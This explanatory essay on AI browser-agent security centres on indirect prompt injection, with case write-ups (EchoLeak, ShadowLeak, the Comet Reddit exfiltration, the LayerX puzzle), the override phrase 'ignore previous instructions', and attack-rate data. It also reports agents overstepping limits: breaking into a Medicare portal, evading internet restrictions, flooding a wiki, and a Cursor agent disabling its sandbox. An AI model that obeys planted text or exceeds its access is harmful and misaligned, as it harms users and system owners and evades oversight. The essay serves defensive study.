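All the agents could use pages as the logged-in user sees them, including personal details, although Atlas in Agent Mode needed the user's permission first. Copilot could freely read several tabs but couldn't type into a page, so it had fewer ways to pass on what it had read. Only Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside a page, which makes an error or a successful attack much more serious. Anthropic reduces this danger by blocking it from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

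A "no" in the table may not indicate reliable protection. Some agents were technically unable to perform an action, while others could have done it but refused, and the tests couldn't always distinguish the two. An attacker may overcome a refusal with a planted instruction. Updates can also change the results. Gemini couldn't type into pages in the early experiments but gained the ability in late January.

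Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid these browsers until their security improves. That seems sensible for a browser logged in to someone's bank and email, but too strict for one that has no accounts and only looks up train times. The University of Washington's announcement noted that Firefox's agent was the least risky and the most limited. It received only a page's text, and only when the user pressed a button to summarise the page. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the study, but Edge was the only browser whose agent freely read tabs from several sites.

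### Unrequested actions, from WebGPT to 2026

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues wrote that if WebGPT could fill in web forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If it did this by chance during training, they expected that training would probably reward it. They judged the actual risk very low because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, and wasn't capable enough to get around those limits. They argued that developers should have stronger proof of safety before giving more capable models web access, even during training.

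Later agents could do much more. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), researchers checked every action by hand before letting it run because they had noticed that web agents could generate harmful actions. This works for an experiment but is too slow for most products.

By 2026, OpenAI's agents were editing a wiki, though for a different purpose than Nakano and colleagues had imagined. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Some posts were messages for other agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site.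 OpenAI acknowledged in September that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people. AISI had given the agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

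AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers for cyber misuse. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. OpenAI also stressed that the configuration did not reflect ordinary deployment. OpenAI reported that in a separate cybersecurity test in July, its own agents, also with reduced safeguards, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems.

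Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten runs: nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models misbehave, even under the same conditions, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

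In some runs that AISI describes, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. A customer who insists on a room in a fully booked hotel gives an agent a similar problem, so a deployer should make it acceptable for the agent to report failure. That may not be enough, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

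In the Australian case, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was doing ordinary research on medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, only to aggregate statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

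*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case doesn't show that ChatGPT would do the same. But nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, which makes the case more relevant to products than AISI's test. A deployer can't assume that an agent given a harmless task will do no harm.

It also took a long time to discover and report the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, and staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the message. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and asked why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).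 AISI noticed unusual network traffic and stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Any company whose product can act online needs to monitor the agent while it works and keep records that investigators can use afterwards.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If each notice corresponded to one run, 100 incidents in a billion runs would be a rate of one in ten million. The true rate among agents with web access could be much higher, because many of the runs may have lacked that access and the review may have missed incidents. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely this behaviour is outside testing.

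*OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Straits Times attributes the agent's access to a configuration error. In a deployed product, too, a setting labelled "offline" only works if the network enforces it, so the deployer should test whether the system can reach an outside site.

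OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. It now believes that frontier training should have "no internet access", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, and its models practise browsing on stored pages instead. In 2021, WebGPT had live internet access during training. The change fits Nakano and colleagues' argument that safety requirements should rise with capability, though OpenAI made it only after several incidents.

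Agents that use OpenAI's web search have live internet access by default. If a deployed agent enters a system without permission, the system's owner suffers the same harm as if it had happened during training. There is still a case for stricter limits during training, because training can reward a harmful shortcut and make the model more likely to use it again, while a single booking by a deployed agent doesn't change the model's weights.

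## How can text on a web page take control of the system?

Outsiders can deliberately steer a system by placing instructions on a web page that it will read. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, takes little technical skill, and the attacker never has to contact the system directly. In the Medicare portal case, by contrast, nobody told OpenAI's agent to break in.

### One sequence of tokens

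Once the travel assistant has opened the reviews of the Hotel Aurora, its model calculates the probability of each possible next token given a single sequence that includes the page:

P(next token | instructions, request, page)

A sentence in a review can change this probability just as a sentence from the customer can. The label marking the review as tool output is also just text in the sequence.

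An operating system won't open a file for a user who lacks permission, however the user words the request. A language model has no such check. Training makes it more likely to put instructions from the deployer and the user above those on a web page, but doesn't guarantee this, just as it doesn't guarantee refusals.

Training a model to ignore every instruction on a page wouldn't work either, because users often want it to follow some of them. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow written instructions. The customer might ask the assistant to arrange a late arrival in the way the hotel's website describes, and the hotel's instructions might include emailing the booking number to the front desk. A planted request to email the number somewhere else looks almost the same.

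Early research on these attacks mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of attacks through content that a system retrieves, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a test assistant on GPT-4 with simulated search, email and memory. They also hid instructions in their own test pages to test Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser.

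In one session, a researcher posing as a user asked Bing Chat about the weather. The chatbot then asked about his plans and his work, learned that he was a journalist, and obtained a name. It urged him to open a link that contained the name in scrambled form. The planted text contained the goal and an instruction not to raise suspicion, but the model came up with the conversation itself. Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat obeyed some web-page instructions that it would have blocked if a user had typed them. These were chosen demonstrations, so they show that the attack was possible in 2023 but not how often it worked.

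### A review addressed to the assistant

Suppose someone posts a review of the Hotel Aurora that includes a paragraph addressed to AI assistants. The paragraph claims the hotel honours its online prices only for guests whose contact details are registered on another website, and gives that site's address. Four things have to happen before this harms the customer.

The attack works only if the assistant reads the review. The assistant might open a different site, or its software might cut off a long page before the review appears. An attacker can improve the odds by posting on many pages or by using the techniques companies use to rank highly in search results. The customer may never notice the text, since white letters on a white background are invisible to her but remain in the text the software extracts.

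For the attack to work, the model must then follow the instructions on the page. Registering a guest sounds like a normal part of booking a room, so the model may treat it as a step in its task. Brave observed something similar in May 2026, when it asked Mozilla's Tabstack to summarise a page with hidden instructions. The agent went to a form on another site, entered the whole conversation and submitted it, and never summarised the page. In its written reasoning, it described the hidden text as directions for producing the summary. Such reasoning doesn't always show accurately why a model acted, but here it matches what the agent did. Mozilla confirmed the problem within a day and had fixed it by 1 June.

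The system must also have access to something valuable. The reviewer could ask for the customer's name and travel dates, which are already in the assistant's context, and for other bookings if the assistant can look them up. A deployer can estimate the worst case by imagining that the reviewer has direct access to the assistant's tools.

Finally, the output has to have an effect. If the assistant can open any address, it can send the customer's details by opening one that contains them. Anthropic's fetch tool would probably block this, because an address with her details filled in hasn't appeared in the conversation before. Brave found that planted text could also manipulate Cotypist, a Mac program that suggests the next words as someone types, even though it runs entirely on the user's computer. But Cotypist can only make suggestions, which the user has to press a key to accept.

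The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. A deployer can therefore stop this attack by making any one step impossible, even if the model obeys every planted instruction it reads.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Many websites store records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. Suppose the Hotel Aurora's website looks up bookings by surname, and it pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. An attacker can type SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection. Willison based the term "prompt injection" on it in 2022 because both attacks involve mixing trusted and untrusted text.

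Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats anything the visitor typed as a surname, even if it is valid SQL.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, one of its technical directors, warns there that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Security engineers who take the comparison too literally may expect a similar remedy, and he argues that none exists for current models. A database handles commands and data differently, while a model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark page text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but this adds a distinction that the underlying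 technology doesn't have.

David C prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who has fewer. For example, a reviewer who can't charge the customer's card could trick the travel assistant into charging it. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce how often a language model is tricked and how much damage results. He suggests that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

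He says it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, though this is an unproven prediction. Someone might design a model that receives instructions and data through separate inputs. This separation works for databases because data such as a surname never needs to affect which command the database runs. But a hotel review should affect which hotel the assistant books, so even with separate inputs, the model would have to distinguish a guest's honest warning about noise from a rival hotel's lie.

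David C's concern also comes from the history of SQL injection, which dates from the late 1990s and peaked around 2010, after programmers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Safer defaults made the attack rare only after about a decade of break-ins and data leaks. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he fears a similar wave of breaches.

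### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's rule for avoiding data theft doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. He warns against combining three things in one system:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

An attacker can steal data this way only if the system has private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. The travel assistant meets all three conditions, because it has the customer's details, reads strangers' reviews and opens live web addresses.

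One tool can meet more than one condition. An email account, for example, holds private messages and accepts text from anyone who knows the address. The ways data can leave a system are easy to overlook, because it can leak data by loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. Willison reports that companies usually respond to these attacks by closing the route the data took. This can work well against data theft, but the model remains just as likely to follow the next planted instruction.

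The rule covers only attacks that steal data. *Trust No AI* (2024) groups prompt injections by the three traditional concerns of computer security: confidentiality, integrity (keeping data and actions correct) and availability (keeping the system working). Willison's conditions concern only the first. A reviewer could get the assistant to book the penthouse, or to leave a competing hotel out of its recommendations, without learning anything about the customer. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results. They also planted text that made a simulated assistant forward it to everyone in the user's address book. In another test, planted text stayed in the assistant's memory and took effect again in a later session.

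Some attacks prepare for a later theft. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks a browser agent to read an update about a billing system and summarise the next steps. A planted note claims that the work can't continue until an access request is cleared, and links to a consent page on another site. If the agent approves the request, no private data leaves at that moment, but an outside program may gain lasting access to the user's account, and the attacker would no longer need the agent.

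A deployer therefore has to consider what a system can change as well as what it can reveal. If an assistant reads reviews and can spend a customer's money, a malicious review could cause it to make harmful bookings even if it cannot leak her data.

### EchoLeak and the image nobody clicked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal those emails and files by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

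The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot's search could bring the email into the model's context alongside the company's own documents. The instructions led the model to put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's software loaded images automatically, so displaying the reply sent the information to the attacker. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, and the employee might notice only a broken image.

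Microsoft had protections against each part of this attack. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the email read like a request to a human colleague. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it missed one way of writing them. The software blocked images from unapproved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites on request. Copilot couldn't send emails itself, so someone applying Willison's rule might have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

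Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, about a month before Aim Security published its findings. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on them. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips images and some links from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly lets companies keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. The second change makes Copilot less useful, because employees often ask about emails from customers and suppliers.

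*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both assumed that the attack required no action from the victim.

EchoLeak could let an attacker use prompt injection to steal data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. This made it more dangerous than a similar Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in July 2024, which according to *Trust No AI* required the user to click a link. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which attackers turned prompt injection into actual data theft from a commercial AI product. That claim is too strong, because the only known attackers were researchers, and Willison lists more than a dozen earlier demonstrations of data theft from commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023.

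Blocking images would not have stopped ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and then open a web address containing what it had found. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or employer. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no public evidence of victims.

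### How a logged-in browser carries data between sites

When someone logs in to a website, her browser usually stores a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends back with every later request so the site can recognise her. A browser agent's requests carry the same cookies, so her email provider treats those requests as hers.

The same-origin policy normally keeps the site she is reading from using this access. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* defines a page's origin as the combination of its scheme (such as https), host name and port number. A script on one page can read data from another only if:

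origin(script) = origin(data)

Browsers apply this test to scripts, not to people. A user can read a message in her email account and type it into a public forum, and the browser won't stop her. An agent with the same powers can also open her email and type the message into the forum as she would. No script from the forum reads the email, so there is no violation for the browser to block.

An attacker can plant text on a forum to make a browsing agent move data from one site to another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* compares such text to a script that the agent runs but the browser doesn't recognise as one. Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. Suppose a page displays another site's content in a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise everything visible and enter the summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent may then give the outer site information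 that its own scripts could not read.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, published for Brave in August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated such an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Brave was developing a competing agent called Leo. When a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it gave the model part of the page without separating that text from the user's request.

For the demonstration, they hid instructions in a comment on Reddit, a discussion site, behind a tag that conceals text until a reader clicks it. The user only pressed the button to summarise the page. Comet then opened the user's Perplexity account, found the email address and requested a one-time login code. It read the code in the user's Gmail account, which was already open, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account. The attacker didn't need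 a website to receive the data because the reply was public.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. By Brave's account, Perplexity acknowledged the problem and introduced a fix within two days, but a retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack. This account comes only from Brave, a competitor, but the steps are specific enough for others to check.

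Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from page content before passing them to the model. Willison (2025) replied that nobody had yet demonstrated a convincing way to do this, and he criticised Brave for faulting a rival while building the same kind of product. He expected that agents of this kind could not be made safe. Chaikin and Sahib also recommended that the browser ask the user before sensitive actions and keep the agent separate from everyday browsing. Neither measure depends on the model distinguishing the user's instructions from page content.

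Evidence from outside the industry suggests that the weakness isn't unique to Comet. The University of Washington announced that four of the seven browsers in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy. The researchers successfully attacked ChatGPT Atlas, using one website to steal information from another site embedded in it. In Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome, they found the conditions for similar attacks, which is weaker evidence than a completed attack.

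### Six agents and a rigged puzzle

In June 2026, LayerX, which sells browser security software, reported that it had tricked five AI browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome into giving away login details. In the test, a user opens a malicious page and asks the agent to solve a puzzle on it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The last step requires the agent to fetch a "code" from a link, which redirects to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store software. LayerX had put harmless test login details there in a plain text file, and all six agents copied them to the malicious page.

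LayerX says the agents stopped applying their safety rules because they came to treat everything as a game. This is plausible, but LayerX doesn't report testing the same request on a page without a puzzle, or say how many attempts each product needed. The redirect could also explain the result. The agents followed what looked like a link within the puzzle, and they may not have detected that it had taken them to a private account.

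If the game caused the failure, it might help to train models to recognise text claiming that normal rules no longer apply. If the redirect caused it, the browser could check which site the agent has reached. LayerX also suggests asking the user before an agent copies anything from a logged-in account, which should help in either case if the user reads the question carefully.

LayerX gives the following account of the companies' responses.

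| Product | Company | Date of LayerX's report | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored the report |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed the problem |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a fix, which failed |

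Mascellino (2026) wrote in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that his magazine had contacted the companies, but the article contains no replies. Perplexity may have closed the report for a reason LayerX doesn't mention, and any of the products may have changed since June. LayerX doesn't explain what OpenAI changed in Atlas. A different story might still work if OpenAI only taught the model to recognise this puzzle, but the attacker's story matters much less if Atlas now asks the user before it copies from a private account.

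## How common are planted instructions, and how often do they work?

The attacks on Copilot, Comet and the other products were demonstrations. They show that an attack can work, but not how likely one is. To estimate the risk, a deployer needs four quantities: how many web pages carry instructions for AI systems, how often its own system opens such a page, how often the model follows the instructions, and how much harm results. Even a model that follows 8% of planted instructions puts almost nobody at risk if it almost never encounters one.

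### Two scans of the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and then reviewed the matches, since many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. These appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million, and on only 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

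Khodayari and colleagues also queried two services that scan machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The extra cases add variety, but they can't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are, because the researchers searched the services directly for pages containing the phrases.

About 70% of the instances are in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code. Half of all instances are in headers, the technical details a server sends with a page. A tool that gives the model only a page's text would leave out the headers, so the model would never receive those instructions.

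Many of the instructions aren't malicious. More than half (8,469) tell the model to produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, but the main targets are programs that copy websites in bulk, and an owner who only wants to be left alone might write the same thing. Another 4,093 try to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 try to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. There are 1,521 that promote a product, source or person, including 502 that demand a positive review. Only 13 try to obtain secrets or a system's hidden instructions. (Some instances count towards more than one aim.)

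Site operators wrote about 81% of the planted instructions in Common Crawl. Visitors wrote less than 2%, in contributions such as forum comments, on 127 pages. A hostile review of the Hotel Aurora would belong to this second group.

Google (2026) scanned several editions of the same archive. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and had people review the results. Google mostly found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site had text meant to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Some sites carried commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. It found few attempts at data theft, and these were crude.

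Google also found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl collects somewhat different pages each time, so part of the increase may come from changes in the sample.

The security company Forcepoint ran its own search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint's researchers took the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found repeated wording, with 54 templates covering 95% of instances. Copying could explain much of this, because people share jokes and reuse code. A few site owners can also account for many pages. One template, which asks for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

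### What the scans miss

Common Crawl leaves out pages behind logins, most social media and private email, so neither scan could have found an email like the one in the EchoLeak attack. An attacker who has chosen a victim has no reason to put instructions on a public page if an email or a shared document will reach that person directly. A hostile site can also show the instructions only to AI agents and send a harmless version of the page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

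Searching for known phrases also misses instructions that are worded differently. The review that told assistants to register hotel guests on another website would probably pass unnoticed, because it reads like booking advice. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instances they found tell the model outright to replace its task, and they suggest that defenders look for this pattern first. But many of the search phrases were themselves commands to drop a task, so the search was bound to find mostly such instructions. It also missed instructions in images and many in other languages. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, and nobody knows how many carefully written instructions exist.

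### How often a system meets one

A deployed system doesn't read pages at random, so the rate at which it encounters planted instructions may differ from the average across a crawl. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates among sites ranked between 100,000 and a million. Job listings and shopping sites had raised rates even among fairly popular sites, while rates for banking and air travel were relatively low. A travel assistant that stays on large booking sites may therefore encounter fewer planted instructions than the average of 8 per million pages suggests, and a recruiting tool may encounter more.

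Deployers can measure how often their own products encounter planted instructions by recording the pages a system opens and searching them for the phrases used in the scans. The search would have the same gaps as the scans, but it would cover the pages their products actually visit.

### Summaries by 13 models

To measure how often models follow planted instructions, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, the page's code, the full response from the server, and a structured snapshot of the displayed page. The researchers checked all 5,200 trials by hand.

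The models obeyed the planted instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. On plain text, small models obeyed most often, at 8%, and the other groups obeyed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for code and for snapshots, and 0.2% for the full response. Khodayari and colleagues think the richer formats help because they contain signs that the text was hidden. But a fifth of the trials with code and a quarter of those with full responses ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so those trials don't show that the model resisted the instructions.

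The attackers in this test made very little effort. The people who wrote the instructions hadn't tailored them to these models, each instruction had one try per model and format, and nobody reworded an instruction after it failed. The models had no tools and none of a product's additional safeguards. Plain text normally leaves out headers and code comments, so in some trials the model may not have received the instruction at all. If so, the models obeyed more than 3.9% of the instructions they did receive.

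In six trials, the model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### Tests by the developers

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection test reported. The card also warns that in some circumstances Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

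The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real use, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce it about one time in twenty. Attackers also aren't limited to Anthropic's scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two main tests of indirect prompt injection, neither of which covers browsing alone. One uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The other uses 1,810 attacks from competitions to break AI systems, which the security firm Gray Swan ran in early 2026. These attacks use planted text to try to make an agent steal or destroy data, damage a system or move money.

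Two older results show how much the conditions matter. In late 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. VentureBeat reports attack success rates for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for one attempt and for 200 when the model operates a graphical interface, as a person would with a mouse.

| Model and setting | Attacker and number of tries | Safeguards | Attack success |
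|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 0% of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 tries | Unconfirmed | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan test | Attacks from 2026 arenas, 15 tries per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | Attacks from 2026 arenas, 15 tries per scenario | Unconfirmed | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | Automated attacker, average per try | Not stated | 0.21% |
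| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 try | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 tries | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 tries | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Adaptive attacker, 100 tries per environment, average per try | Off | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Adaptive attacker, 100 tries per environment, average per try | On | 1.4% |

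Readers can't use the table to rank the products. Opus 5 and Astra both faced a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, but the attacks and safeguards may have differed. Some rows give the share of single attempts that worked, and others give the chance that at least one of several attempts worked. The second figure can't be calculated from the first without knowing how the successes are spread across environments. If 1.4% of attempts succeed and each environment gets 100 attempts, the successes could all be in a few environments, but if every environment were equally vulnerable, about 76% of them would fail at least once.

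Astra's training probably explains part of the gap between its two results. OpenAI trained Astra using an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type, so OpenAI's own test measures resistance to attacks like those in training. People wrote the arena attacks, which have no such connection to Astra's training. But Gray Swan selected the 1,810 attacks from earlier rounds, so someone who spent a week attacking Astra itself might succeed more often.

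OpenAI also reports a browsing test in which an agent could reach a simulated message board containing requests to disclose private information and approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, though it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary browsing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that Sol's 3.77% failure rate against GPT-Red isn't the probability of a breach in a deployed product.

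A deployer that chooses a cheaper model may get less protection. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). But Haiku was less resistant to planted instructions than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, mostly when operating a graphical interface. Most of these tests excluded the safeguards Anthropic adds in production.

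VentureBeat reviewed developers' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, including browsing, and OpenAI for one. It found none from Google for Gemini, so there were no developer results to compare for that model.

### From one page to a thousand

Low rates can add up when a system reads many pages. Let q be the chance that a page is hostile, p the chance that the model obeys a hostile page, and n the number of pages it reads. If the pages are independent, the chance that the model obeys at least once is:

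1 − (1 − qp)^n

Suppose one page in a thousand contains planted instructions (q = 0.001) and the model follows them 5% of the time (p = 0.05). The chance of failure on any one page is then qp = 0.00005, and the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 pages is 1 − 0.99995^1000, or about 5%.

That value of q is deliberately high. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 pages per million, and using that rate lowers the chance to about 0.04%, or one in 2,500. This estimate still counts every prank as hostile, but it leaves out the instructions the scan missed.

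A company may have to plan for a risk that an individual customer could reasonably ignore. Suppose it has 10,000 customers whose assistants read 100 pages each, for a total of a million pages. If one page in a thousand is hostile, the company should expect about 50 failures. If 8 pages per million are hostile, the chance of at least one failure is about 33%.

Real failures would probably come in clusters, because a model that obeys one copy of a template will often obey the others. An effective instruction on a popular page could affect hundreds of customers on the same day. The formula also counts obeyed instructions whether or not they cause harm. In the summarisation trials, a reply in German counted as a success for the attacker, while the Gray Swan attacks aim at harmful actions. To estimate harm, a deployer would have to multiply qp by the chance that obeying causes damage, which depends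 on what the system is allowed to do.

### When someone chooses the victim

The formula fails for targeted attacks because q no longer describes the web in general. If an attacker emails instructions to an employee whose assistant reads all incoming mail, the chance that the assistant reads them is close to 1, even if it rarely reads public pages.

Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly, as they can with jailbreaks. Against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 tries would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate was lower, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others.

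An attacker can subscribe to most commercial assistants, make these attempts on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked. The victim's company would then see one message instead of 200. So even if the deployer expects to block anyone who sends a suspicious message, a test that gives an adaptive attacker many tries is a better guide to targeted attacks than the average success rate for a single try.

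### Demonstrations and victims

Researchers often publish demonstrations of attacks. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covered four by separate teams within ten days, including attacks on Claude for Chrome and on an agent's memory. In October, the security company Forever Security described weaknesses in the browsers built into five AI coding assistants. Only some demonstrations involve a model that obeys planted text. Among the five assistants, Cursor was the clearest case of this, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

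A page showed the developer a harmless-looking setup button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer had to approve it by pressing a single key. When Cursor's sandbox, a restricted area for running code, blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The command only opened a calculator, but a real attacker could have used the same method to run harmful software on a developer's computer. The demonstration isn't evidence that anyone did. The attack doesn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

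In another case, Forever Security says it found a planted instruction file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for coding agents to install malicious software and send out session tokens, which can give an attacker access to accounts. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It later reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

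This is evidence that someone has used planted instructions against a real target. It is weaker evidence about web browsing, because Forever Security couldn't establish how the file got there and only assumes a compromised website delivered it. The account also comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

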